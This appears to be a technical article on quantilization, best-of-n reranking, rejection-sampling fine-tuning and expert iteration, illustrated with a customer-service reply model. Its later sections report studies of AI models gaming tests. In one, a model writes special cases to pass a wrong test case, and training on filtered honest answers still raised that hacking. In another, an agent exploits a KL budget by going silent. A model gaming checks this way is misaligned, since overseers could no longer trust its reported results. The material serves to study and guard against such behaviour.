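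At the same cap, the quantilizer picks somewhat higher-scoring replies. On average, the winner of 16 draws outscores 94.1% of the clone's replies, while a random pick from the top sixteenth outscores 96.9%. The shop could get that pick by drawing until a reply scores in the top sixteenth, which also takes 16 draws on average, but it would first have to find the threshold score.

### What the cap leaves open

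A cap on how much harm can multiply helps little if the clone often does harm. Best-of-16 can raise the clone's rate of unchecked refund promises from 1% of replies to about 15%. Suppose the hidden harm averages 50 cents per reply. The cap then guarantees only that the average harm under best-of-16 stays below $8. To be certain of coming out ahead, the shop would need selection to raise whatever the score measures by more than $7.50 per reply.

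The cap also limits only how much more common an output can become, not how much rarer. A few of the shop's agents may tell customers that a chair they own is unsafe, which lowers the rating but prevents an injury. Selection can make such warnings almost disappear without exceeding the cap.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into an explicit score and a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part, averaged over the human demonstrations, is no worse than some fixed loss. The strategy with the best guarantee then depends on how the hidden part can vary.

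| What the score may have left out | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Great harm, but no great benefit | Quantilizing |
| Great benefit, but no great harm | Taking the top-scoring action or plain imitation, depending on the numbers |
| Great harm and great benefit | Plain imitation |

The last row describes a shop whose agents sometimes prevent an injury and sometimes make a ruinous promise. The benefits and losses may cancel out in the transcripts. If customers rate promises above warnings, any selection upsets that balance, and the resulting loss has no limit.

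Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations and a deliberately flawed score. For a one-legged hopping robot, the score measured how far it leaned forward, while the real aim was to travel forward without falling. In a pinball game, the designer did not want players to trap the ball between two bumpers, but the score did not account for this. In the third task, a car earned points for being far to the right instead of for reaching the finish quickly. Agents trained by reinforcement learning exploited all three scores, and the quantilizers outperformed them on the true measure.

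The comparison with plain imitation was less favorable. A quantilizer that cloned only the top 1% of demonstrations clearly beat imitation on the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. They may have done worse because they had little to learn from, since a tenth of the 380 recorded pinball games is only 38. The guarantee applies to the exact quantilizer, and a clone trained on a few dozen episodes may differ greatly from it.

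Quantilizing also needs a trustworthy base distribution, and a record of human behavior may not be one. For *Matilda*, a paper on predicting human chess moves, Carlson (2026) checked the accounts behind the games on Lichess, a public chess site. Among moves by players rated above 3000, the site's highest ratings, between 76% and 98% came from openly labeled chess programs or from accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules. A model that cloned unfiltered games at that level would mostly imitate machines.

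### Selecting once and selecting at every step

According to MIRI's summary, quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and the same problem arises in chats. Suppose that in each of a chat's 20 replies, the agent either agrees with the customer or politely corrects them. Human agents do each half the time, and the satisfaction model always scores agreement higher. The clone agrees 20 times in a row in about one chat in a million.

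If the shop drafts eight versions of each reply and sends the best, the chance that a reply agrees with the customer rises to 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%. In 92% of 20-reply chats, every reply then agrees. A human agent might well have written any one of these replies, but hardly any human agent would write all 20.

Now suppose the shop has the clone write eight complete chats, again 160 replies, and keeps the chat with the highest total score. At most eight in a million chats chosen this way would contain only agreements. The chosen chat would contain about 13 agreements instead of the usual ten.

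| Best-of-8 applied to | Most that selection can multiply the probability of a whole chat | KL divergence per chat |
|---|---|---|
| The whole chat | 8 | at most 1.2 nats |
| Each of 20 replies | 8²⁰, about 10¹⁸ | at most about 24 nats |

A real customer will not repeat a conversation eight times so that the builder can pick the best version. Selecting whole episodes is therefore practical only where the builder can rerun the task, for example when an agent repairs a copy of the shop's website.

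Selection at every step is less worrying if the harm just adds up. If the clone's expected harm per reply stays below some amount k whatever happened earlier in the chat, then best-of-8 causes at most 8k per reply, and its total over 20 replies is at most eight times the clone's limit for those replies. The forum post *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* makes a related assumption, treating the unknown harm as a penalty term in the reward, and gives an efficient algorithm to find the best policy under a limit on that harm. Such a penalty doesn't capture harm that comes from a pattern across replies, such as 20 agreements in a row, unless the description of each situation keeps track of the pattern.

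Harm can also build up across episodes. A commenter on *Explained Simply* points out that if someone quantilizes each day of stock trading separately, correlations between days can compound the harm beyond the bound for a single day.

### Closeness to the imitator and closeness to people

All of these caps compare selected outputs with the clone, which only approximates the agents. If the clone does something once in 10,000 replies that the agents would never do, best-of-16 can raise the rate to 16 in 10,000, an infinite increase relative to the agents' rate of zero. Cohen and colleagues explain why clones retain such behavior, and show how easily an optimizer can exploit it, in their paper on reinforcement learning near an imitator.

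Their proof concerns an ideal imitator that considers every program that might describe the person's behavior, with each program's weight halving for every extra bit of length. Suppose we add a clause to any program that has predicted the person well, so that after a certain event that has never happened before, it stops imitating and pursues the highest reward. The two programs have made identical predictions so far, so the data give no reason to prefer either. If the clause takes 30 bits, the altered program keeps at least 2⁻³⁰ of the original's weight. A policy that waits for the event and then follows the clause therefore has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most 30 × ln 2, or about 21 nats, however long it goes on acting.

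More training data hardly changes the result, because data can rule out such clauses only for events it contains. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows over time, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

Nobody can run this ideal imitator, so the researchers looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral wrote a student's side of a conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. A separate classifier rated how positive the student's replies were, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The agent's KL divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token episode was limited to 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

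The agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tends to make the student silent too, and an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half of the maximum reward. The agent used most of its KL budget on its first few empty replies. Further silence added almost no KL divergence, because Mixtral was by then continuing a transcript in which the teacher did not speak. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also removed blank lines to fit more rewarded turns into the episode.

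GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated Mixtral's own teacher better than the agent with a 20-nat divergence budget in 89% of pairs, and better than the 10-nat agent in 85%. Lengthening the episodes without changing the total budget lowered the average divergence per token, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do what the base model does in only one episode out of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a shy student with silence, so they conclude that the agent's behavior was probably further from people's than from Mixtral's. This is a guess about the training data, and web text does contain garbled transcripts with missing lines. The experiment also did not test the theory's claim that high-reward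 policies tend to be simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward.

Best-of-n is harder to exploit in this way than a trained agent with a KL budget. Suppose the clone has a one in 10,000 chance of falling silent at any given reply. A trained agent can fall silent at the first reply every time with a KL divergence of 9.2 nats. Best-of-8 at each reply may add up to 24 nats over a 20-reply chat, but it can't concentrate them in one reply. It can raise the chance of falling silent to at most eight in 10,000 per reply, or about 1.6% over the chat. After one silent reply, however, the clone is more likely to fall silent again, and selection multiplies that higher probability.

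As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious imitator from earlier work, which asks for help where its candidate models disagree. With high probability, it never assigns an action a higher probability than the person does. A policy within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the person, and if a policy makes no action more than n times as likely as the imitator does, the same limit holds relative to the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for language models.

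### Search and human moves in chess, Go and Diplomacy

In board games, researchers can measure human-likeness directly by comparing a model's move with the one a person made in the same position. The standard measure is move-matching accuracy, which *Chessformer* (2026) defines as the share of positions from real games in which the model predicts the player's move. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that this accuracy can't come close to 100% for amateurs, because the same player doesn't always make the same move in the same position.

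A model can also score higher on this measure by being less varied than people. If players choose one move 60% of the time and another 40%, a model that samples at these frequencies matches them 52% of the time, while a model that always plays the first move matches them 60% of the time. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model plays each move as often as people do.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, tested what happens when a search for winning moves starts from an imitation model. For chess they used Maia, a set of models that each imitate Lichess players of one rating level. For Go they trained their own model on professional games. The search covered 50 continuations per position and weighed the estimated chance of winning against the imitation model's probabilities. A smaller value of the setting c lets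 the search move further from the imitation model. The table gives move-matching accuracy in percent.

| Players predicted | No search | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

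A little search made the models stronger and more like people. With most settings of c, they predicted human moves better and also beat the plain imitator, and with some they won more than 90% of the games against it. A version of the search with adjusted output also predicted the distribution of human moves better. Beyond a certain point, prediction accuracy fell, and it fell sooner for weaker players.

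The likely reason is that good players look ahead and the imitator copies this poorly. Jacob and colleagues estimate that the Maia model for players rated 1900 plays hundreds of rating points below them. Selecting for winning moves then restores some of the looking ahead that these players do themselves. Beginners calculate less, so the same search soon removes their typical mistakes.

Carlson's 2026 model learns how much weight people give to calculation instead of leaving it to a setting. It uses evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish to adjust the probabilities of the 16 most likely moves from Maia-3, a newer imitation model. It is trained to predict the move the person played, not the move that wins. In fast games by players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. Between 2500 and 2800, the model's loss improved by less than 1%, and below 2500, where it had no engine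 evaluations, it did about as well as Maia-3. The top group had only 105 players, but 91% of them became easier to predict.

In Diplomacy, a game in which seven players move armies at the same time, Jacob and colleagues made the tie to the imitator explicit. Their method, piKL, maximizes

expected score − λ × KL(policy‖imitator),

which, if the other players' moves are fixed, gives the exponential tilt with a strength of 1/λ. They tested it on the version of the game without messages between players. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of it. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without any tie to people and predicted human orders about 6% better. Unlike in chess and Go, no setting clearly predicted people better than the imitator alone.

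Different measures of human-likeness can disagree. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) adapted an imitation model to each of 16 famous players and then added search. Adding search lowered move-matching accuracy from 45.5% to 26.3%, a far larger drop than in any of Jacob and colleagues' tests. But it also brought the overall mix of moves closer to the player's own. The distance between the two mixes, measured by sorting moves into a grid and comparing how often each cell occurs, fell from 0.141 to 0.101. The distance between two samples of the same player's games was 0.046.

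Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that the search and the grid may have smoothed out differences. Their baseline also puts the imitator at a disadvantage by having it always play its most probable move. Real players vary their moves, so sampling from the imitator would have been a fairer comparison for a measure of frequencies.

Selection can also lead an imitator into positions that the humans it imitates rarely reached. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) tested this with a team that chose at random between moves from Maia and from a much stronger engine, Leela. In these games, Maia still showed most of the human biases tested, but it was not particularly averse to moving pieces backward compared with Leela. Random alternation is a much milder test than selection by a scorer that keeps steering toward unusual positions.

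### Which scorer makes text more human

For text, Krishna, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *RankGen*, held the number of draws fixed and changed the scorer. They trained a model, also called RankGen, to rate how well a passage continues the text before it. The training taught it to prefer the real next passage of a document over passages from elsewhere in the same document and over passages written by a language model. They then drew 20 continuations from each of four language models and kept the best according to various scores. The table shows the average MAUVE, an automatic measure of how similar a collection of machine text is to human text. Higher values mean greater similarity.

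| How the system chose the text | MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Always the most probable token | 15.4 |
| One ordinary sample | 77.3 |
| Best of 20 by the model's own probability | 65.2 |
| Best of 20 by word overlap with the preceding text | 79.7 |
| Best of 20 by RankGen | 83.4 |

All three rerankers had the same 20-fold cap, but one moved the text away from human writing and two moved it closer. The amount of selection therefore limits how far the text can move but doesn't determine the direction. RankGen had learned to recognize human continuations, so it corrected some of the models' errors, while selecting by the model's own probability favors dull and repetitive text.

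The gain was smaller when a model's ordinary samples already scored well. A model fine-tuned on old books scored 92.6 when it continued such books, and RankGen's best-of-20 raised this only to 93.6. A version that selected every 20 tokens had the best average over all models, at 85.0, but scored 92.2 on this task, slightly below an ordinary sample.

English teachers and writers preferred the version that selects every 20 tokens to ordinary samples in 74.5% of comparisons. They judged which continuation was better, not which one a machine wrote, and most of their reasons were about how well the passage fit the text before it.

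If the clone were a perfect imitator, there would still be a limit on how well anyone could detect selection from a single reply. Suppose a judge knows the scorer and how often the clone writes every possible reply, and sees one reply that is equally likely to be selected or unselected. The judge's best strategy is to guess "selected" whenever the scorer ranks the reply above a certain level. This guess is right at most 62.5% of the time for best-of-2 and 89% for best-of-16. Ordinary readers know neither the scorer nor the frequencies, so they would do worse from a single reply, but each further reply from the same source would give them more evidence.

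## Fine-tuning a model on its own selected samples

With best-of-16, the furniture shop generates 16 replies every time a customer writes. It can instead do the sampling once, in advance. It takes 10,000 past messages, draws 16 replies to each from the clone, and keeps the reply to each message that the satisfaction model scores highest. The shop then fine-tunes the clone on these 10,000 replies with the ordinary imitation loss and sends the new model's first reply to each customer. This saves 15 replies per customer message, so the savings match the 160,000 replies generated for training after about 10,700 messages, leaving aside the cost of the training run.

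Builders call this rejection sampling, or rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Lambert writes that the builder has to choose the prompts, the number of draws and the sampling temperature. Reusing prompts from earlier fine-tuning is simplest but can cause overfitting. The builder then selects either the best output for each prompt or the highest-scoring outputs overall. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four outputs each, picking the five highest scores overall takes two outputs for one prompt and none for another. In the shop, that rule would again favor customers who are easy to please, while picking one winner per message leaves the mix of customers unchanged.

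### Why the training looks like imitation

The training loss contains no score. Suppose the satisfaction model always rates a refund above a replacement, and the clone offers refunds for 30% of late parcels. The probability that at least one of four draws offers a refund is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, so 76% of the winners are refunds. Training matches the frequencies in its data, so the new model learns to offer refunds 76% of the time, as it would if it were cloned from a more generous team of agents. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the new model reproduces the best-of-4 distribution in a single draw, and its KL divergence from the old clone is 0.45 nats.

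*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) restates a known result that holds for any acceptance rule. The accepted samples follow the distribution that maximizes an average reward minus a KL penalty, where the reward for an output is the strength of the penalty times the logarithm of the output's chance of acceptance. A builder who only filters and imitates is therefore training toward the solution of a reinforcement learning problem with a KL penalty, without specifying the penalty.

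For the best of K, this gives a reward of (K − 1) ln u, as in best-of-n sampling, where u is the output's quantile. Moving a reply from the 1st percentile to the 2nd then raises the reward as much as moving one from the 50th to the 100th. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) note that such a reward mainly teaches a model to avoid bad outputs, and they conjecture that this makes the reward harder to exploit. However, a very bad reply that the scorer ranks above everything else still becomes K times as likely, as it does under reranking.

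The implied penalty is useful for diffusion image generators, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. The probability that such a model gives a finished picture is hard to compute, so a builder can't calculate the usual KL penalty, but selecting samples imposes one anyway. Anil and colleagues also change the acceptance rule to protect variety. When their model generates molecules, they keep only one copy of each distinct stable molecule. If eight of the shop's ten passing replies to a message were identical and the other two were each different, this rule would cut the repeated reply's share of the training examples from 80% to a third.

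### Ranking, checking and distilling

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) ranks the samples for each prompt and trains on the top one. Only the order matters, so rescaling the reward has no effect. Sampling, scoring and training happen separately, so only one model has to be in memory at a time, whereas proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, typically needs four. People can also read the selected samples before the model trains on them, so the shop can notice odd replies that the satisfaction model scores highly. The drawback of ranking is that it always selects a sample, so if all 16 replies to a message are wrong, the highest-scoring wrong reply becomes a training example.

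When outputs have a checkable answer, the builder can keep only the correct ones. This avoids training on the best of several wrong outputs, but it shifts the data toward easy problems. With four draws, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time contributes 3.6 correct solutions on average, and one that it solves 10% of the time contributes 0.4. Keeping at most one solution per problem reduces this imbalance from 9:1 to about 3:1, but the harder problem still contributes nothing about two times out of three.

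Plain imitation of the winners also makes poor use of the samples, since it discards all the others. Gui and colleagues found that it barely improved their model, so they also trained on the worst of n. For an exact best-of-n policy, they calculate how much more the log-probability of the best sample should exceed that of the worst, on average, than it does under the base model. The difference is

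(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

which is 1 nat for n = 2 and about 18 nats for n = 8. The builder therefore knows how far to push the two apart and doesn't need to tune it.

Training on this gap alone lets the model lower the probability of both samples, as long as the worse one falls further. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and in practice it tended to go to very long ones. Gui and colleagues prevented this by adding the imitation loss on the winners, a combination they call BoNBoN. They tested it with n = 8 on a 2.8-billion-parameter model that wrote dialogue replies and summaries. Standard methods that train on preferred and rejected pairs could match its win rate against the base model, but only with much larger side effects, such as nearly doubling the average response length. These tests used an off-the-shelf reward model in place of true quality, so they show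 how well each method achieves its training target but provide little evidence about what happens when the scorer is wrong.

Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat the problem as matching the model's distribution to the best-of-n distribution, which can be done in two directions. The forward KL divergence, of the best-of-n distribution from the model, penalizes the model for failing to write what best-of-n would return. Minimizing it is the same as imitating the selected samples. The backward KL divergence, of the model from best-of-n, penalizes outputs that best-of-n would rarely return, and minimizing it requires a form of reinforcement learning with rewards based on estimated quantiles.

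A perfect model brings both divergences to zero, but an imperfect one has to trade one off against the other. Suppose half of the winning replies are short fixes and the other half are long apologies. A model that writes only short fixes has a backward divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and an infinite forward divergence. Minimizing the forward divergence therefore preserves variety but can put probability on replies that would seldom win, while minimizing the backward divergence can drop good kinds of reply. On a summarization task, minimizing an equal mix of the two kept both low and reached about the same score quantiles as minimizing the backward divergence alone. Minimizing only the forward divergence reached lower quantiles.

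Sessa and colleagues recommend a version that needs only three samples per prompt, one from the model in training and two from a copy that slowly follows it. On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, it gained more reward for a given KL divergence than ordinary reinforcement learning did at any of four penalty strengths. It requires less sampling but makes training more complicated. It also doesn't train only on selected samples, so there is no fixed set of them for people to read before training.

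### How close imitation comes to reinforcement learning

If models learned a great deal from failed samples, methods that discard those samples should do clearly worse. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics problems, using a program to check the final answers. In each iteration, the model wrote four solutions to each of 1,024 problems and trained on the result.

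Their simplest method, RAFT, trains the model to imitate only its correct solutions. When the model takes several training steps on the same samples, it changes from the version that wrote them. RAFT++ corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the earlier version, with a cap on the weight.

The reinforcement learning methods also use the incorrect solutions. Reinforce gives correct solutions a reward of 1 and incorrect ones −1, so training makes correct solutions more likely and incorrect ones less likely. PPO adds a second network that estimates the expected reward. GRPO, which became popular after DeepSeek used it to train its R1 model, compares each solution with the others for the same problem by subtracting their average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. The table gives average accuracy, in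 percent, on three sets of test problems.

| Method | Trains on failures | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | LLaMA-3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | no | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Plain RAFT came within 0.2 points of PPO on the larger model and within 1.0 on the smaller one. RAFT++ beat PPO on both and came within 0.2 and 0.8 points of GRPO. These differences are too small to rank the best methods with confidence, but they show that most of the improvement was possible without training on any failed samples.

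RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. Over the same period, RAFT++'s entropy, a measure of how varied a model's output is, fell much faster. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a model trained only on its successes soon stops trying different lines of reasoning, which leaves the filter little to choose between. A further run on the smaller model somewhat supports their explanation, since raising the upper cap on the token weights kept the entropy steadier and accuracy on the training problems ended up higher.

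Xiong and colleagues also asked why GRPO beats Reinforce. When all four solutions to a problem are wrong, Reinforce lowers the probability of all four without showing the model what to write instead. These problems have no effect in GRPO, because it subtracts the average reward from each reward, and four equal rewards all become zero. Removing these problems from Reinforce's training data brought a large gain, while removing the problems with four correct solutions did little. They then removed both kinds, and this method matched GRPO, with 56.4% on the larger model and 28.5% on the smaller one.

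Their conclusion that GRPO works mainly by discarding the hopeless problems is plausible, but one of their tests doesn't fit it. Subtracting the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation also gives those problems zero weight, so it should have helped Reinforce in the same way. It brought no improvement and increased the KL divergence, which leaves some of GRPO's advantage unexplained.

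The checking program scored final answers almost perfectly, so these experiments could not show the overoptimization that a learned reward model causes. They are better evidence of how much information a builder loses by discarding failures than of how much selection is safe.

### What laboratories have documented

Lambert calls rejection sampling "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods in preference fine-tuning." Developers can apply it after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, and no standard recipe exists. His examples include OpenAI's WebGPT and its research on reward models that grade single steps of reasoning, Anthropic's early helpful and harmless assistant, and Meta's Llama 2 chat models of 2023. These uses differ, since WebGPT's best-of-64 result came from reranking at run time, whereas Sessa and colleagues describe Llama 2 as fine-tuned on best-of-n samples.

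Newer papers from company labs mostly test the method rather than report its use in a product. Sessa's group experimented on Google's Gemma models, and Xiong's group included Salesforce researchers. Missing details, such as the number of samples drawn, matter because they determine how strong the selection was.

To test whether the reward model provides a useful signal, Lambert suggests training a second model on samples picked at random from the same pool, the same control that works for demonstrations.

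### Perfect labels and a worse model

Filtering samples by their final answers does not check how the model reached them. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, vgillioz and turntrout, 2025) tested what a model learns from samples whose answers are all acceptable. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails the wrong test, so the only way to pass every test is to write a special case for that input, which the researchers counted as a hack.

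To produce the training data, they instructed the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and told it that it would get no reward otherwise. According to a language model judge, 28% of the resulting programs were hacks. They sampled ten answers to each problem, removed the hacks and picked one of the remaining answers at random. They dropped a problem if all ten answers were hacks, which left 146 examples. Azarbal also read many of these, searched for telltale words such as "incorrect" and "test", and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed.

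The researchers then fine-tuned the model on these honest answers in two ways. The first kept the instruction to pass the tests at any cost in each example. The second, which they call re-contextualization, replaced that instruction with a harmless prompt, so the model learned to give the same answers without being pushed toward hacking. Both models then solved new problems of the same kind.

The model trained with the original instruction hacked less than before, as expected after training only on honest answers. The re-contextualized model hacked significantly more, even though it had trained on the same answers. It hacked nearly as often as a model trained with the original instruction only on hacks. That last comparison somewhat overstates the effect because, as one commenter pointed out, training on hacks with the instruction in place may partly teach a model to hack only when told to.

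The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each program. Half of the 146 reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified one of them as wrong. For a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, the model noticed that a test expected 20 when the correct answer was 0. It considered adding a condition to get around this, then wrote the correct function. Such reasoning made sense under the original instruction, but the examples omitted that instruction, so they taught the model to think about satisfying the tests when nobody had asked it to.

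Most of the reasoning was less suspicious than the published examples. When a commenter asked for a random sample of ten texts, Azarbal judged two to be as suspicious as those examples, one borderline and seven innocent.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* also considers whether the cause is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output through patterns unrelated to the output's meaning. This seems to work best when the two models share the same origin, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Re-contextualized training made GPT-4o hack more than before. It made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini hack less than before, because they had started with high rates. But all three models hacked more than they did after training with the original instruction. The content of the reasoning therefore explains at least part of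 the effect. Subliminal learning may add to it in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

Commenters offered other explanations. One suspected that the judge had let hacks through, but the effect had also appeared in an earlier multiple-choice version of the task, which needed no judge. Another suggested that the filter removed the problems where the model tends to hack, leaving mostly problems where it talks about hacking without doing it. He gave an 80% chance that picking one honest answer per problem out of several samples would at least halve the effect in the other models. Azarbal replied that the dataset already came from such a procedure. That weakens his explanation but doesn't rule it out, because problems where all ten samples were hacks were still missing from the dataset.

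A third commenter thought that training changes a model's reasoning more easily than its final answers. A small amount of training would then mainly affect the reasoning, and the answers would follow from it. This would also explain why models that often hacked before the training improved. Their reasoning already considered hacks, so the main thing left to learn was the honest endings.

The experiment used one kind of programming task and very few examples, and the researchers consider it almost certain that re-contextualization is not why today's leading models hack their tests. The result shows only that filtering samples by outcome doesn't control everything a model learns from the ones that are kept.

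The amount of selection was also a poor guide to the result. The filter kept the 72% of answers that were honest, which is only about 0.33 nats of selection, and in the right direction. But the model produced those answers under one instruction, and the new model learned to produce them under another. The n-fold cap is relative to the distribution the samples came from, so it doesn't limit how much the model changes if the builder draws the samples with a special prompt and then trains without it.

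Developers may generate samples with a carefully written prompt and then train the model on them without it, because the prompt often produces better answers and training without it makes those answers the default. But if a shop told its customer-reply model to get five-star ratings by any means, kept only the honest replies and trained the model on them without that instruction, the model could still learn to seek high ratings.

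The simplest precaution is to train with the same prompt that produced the samples. Another is to filter the reasoning as well as the answer. Azarbal predicted that if stricter selection halved the share of reasoning that mentions the tests, the effect would shrink by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. Training on the programs without the reasoning would test the explanation more directly, and Azarbal agreed with commenters that the experiment would be valuable.

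## Repeating the loop: expert iteration

After the furniture shop has fine-tuned its clone on the highest-scoring replies, it can sample new replies from the improved model, select the best with the same satisfaction model and train again. Each round starts from a model that is already more likely to produce high-scoring replies, so a few rounds of mild selection can add up to far stronger selection than would be practical at run time.

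### From board games to language models

Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced this kind of loop in 2017 under the name expert iteration, for programs that play board games. A neural network proposes moves, and a tree search tries out continuations of the promising ones. The search usually settles on a better move than the network's first choice, so the network is trained to imitate it. In the next round the search starts from a better network and finds better moves again. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learned in this way from games against itself. The rules of chess define who has won, so the result of a game is the true quality, however many times the loop repeats.

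Language-model versions usually replace the search with plain sampling and keep the outputs that pass a check. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) compares several of them. STaR (2022) generates one solution per problem, always choosing the most probable token, and trains on the correct ones. For problems the model gets wrong, STaR puts the right answer in the prompt and asks for a solution that leads to it. When Singh's group tried this, it produced many more solutions with a correct answer and faulty reasoning. ReST (2023) uses a graded score. It draws one large set of samples, fine-tunes on them several times with a rising score threshold, and mixes in human-written outputs. Singh and colleagues simplified ReST into ReST-EM.

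### The two steps of ReST-EM

In the generate step, the model writes many solutions to each problem, and an automatic check keeps the correct ones. In the improve step, the builder fine-tunes on the kept solutions with the ordinary imitation loss. "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between two steps to raise a lower bound. If p is the model's distribution over answers to a problem, r(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is any other distribution over answers, then

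ln(success rate) ≥ (average of ln r(y) under q) − KL(q‖p).

The generate step picks the q that maximizes the right-hand side. This q is the model's own distribution over answers with the wrong ones removed. The improve step moves p toward this q, which shrinks the KL term. If both steps are exact, neither can lower the bound.

Singh's group tested the method on Google's PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 competition math problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS dataset. The models wrote 32 solutions to each math problem and 64 to each programming problem, and at most 10 correct ones per problem went into training. The cap keeps easy problems, which yield the most correct solutions, from dominating the data.

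Accuracy on new MATH problems rose by 5.9 points for a smaller model and 6.3 for the largest. On APPS the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. Training on human-written solutions helped much less. Model-written solutions still gave better results in a fairer comparison that used one solution per question for about 5,000 questions. The researchers suspect that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own.

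Most of the improvement came in the first round. Later rounds added a little on MATH, but on APPS accuracy fell in the second round while accuracy on the training problems kept rising, which suggests that the model was overfitting to a small set. On MATH, the largest model reached 41.9% after three rounds and 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples, a small gap for a comparison without repeated runs. In another test, training on 4,000 questions gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000, which the researchers attributed to variance in fine-tuning.

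ReST-EM also fine-tunes the original pretrained model in every round, whereas ReST continues from the previous round's model. The two approaches did about equally well on APPS, but restarting from the pretrained model gave much better results on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems.

### How rounds multiply

The amount of selection in such a loop depends on whether the scorer gives grades or only passes and fails. If it gives grades without ties, and each new model reproduces the selected distribution exactly, then k rounds of best-of-n give the same result as one round of best-of-nᵏ. To see why, let u again be a reply's quantile among the original clone's replies. After one round, the new model writes a reply below quantile u with probability uⁿ. In the second round, the best of n replies from this model falls below u only if all n do, which has probability (uⁿ)ⁿ, or u to the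 power n². After k rounds the exponent is nᵏ.

Five rounds of best-of-4 therefore equal one round of best-of-1,024, with a KL divergence of 5.9 nats from the clone, but they need 20 draws per message instead of 1,024. After the first few rounds, each round adds about ln 4, or 1.39 nats, to the divergence. Eight rounds equal best-of-65,536, more selection than in the largest experiment Gao and colleagues ran.

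The table applies this to the earlier example, where one reply in 1,000 offers a refund, a voucher and an apology from the director, and the satisfaction model rates that reply far above the others.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single round | KL from the clone (nats) | Replies that make the ruinous offer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best of 4 | 0.64 | 0.4% | 0.71 |
| 2 | best of 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% | 1.15 |
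| 3 | best of 64 | 3.17 | 6.2% | 1.24 |
| 4 | best of 256 | 4.55 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | best of 1,024 | 5.93 | 64% | −2.4 |

The shop never compares more than four replies at a time. Results improve for three rounds, but the fourth round undoes most of the gain.

With a pass/fail check and exact fitting, only the first round changes the model. If the shop trains on every reply that passes, the new model always passes, so the filter removes nothing in the second round. The KL divergence from the clone stays at ln(1/p), where p is the share of the clone's replies that passed. One reply in five passes the order-number check, so the divergence is 1.61 nats after one round and after fifty. The share of false passes also stays the same, so if one in six of the kept website repairs is a false fix, repeating the loop leaves that share at one in six.

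Later rounds can still change the mix of problems in the training data. A problem on which every sample failed contributes no examples, and a network that shares parameters across problems drifts toward the ones it already solves. Another round adds more examples of those, but none of the unsolved problems unless the model has since learned something that lets it solve them.

### When the model does not fit exactly

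Real fine-tuning reproduces the selected distribution only roughly, so each round may achieve less than the formula predicts, in which case the rule nᵏ overstates the selection. Gui and colleagues, for example, trained on best-of-n samples and saw barely any improvement.

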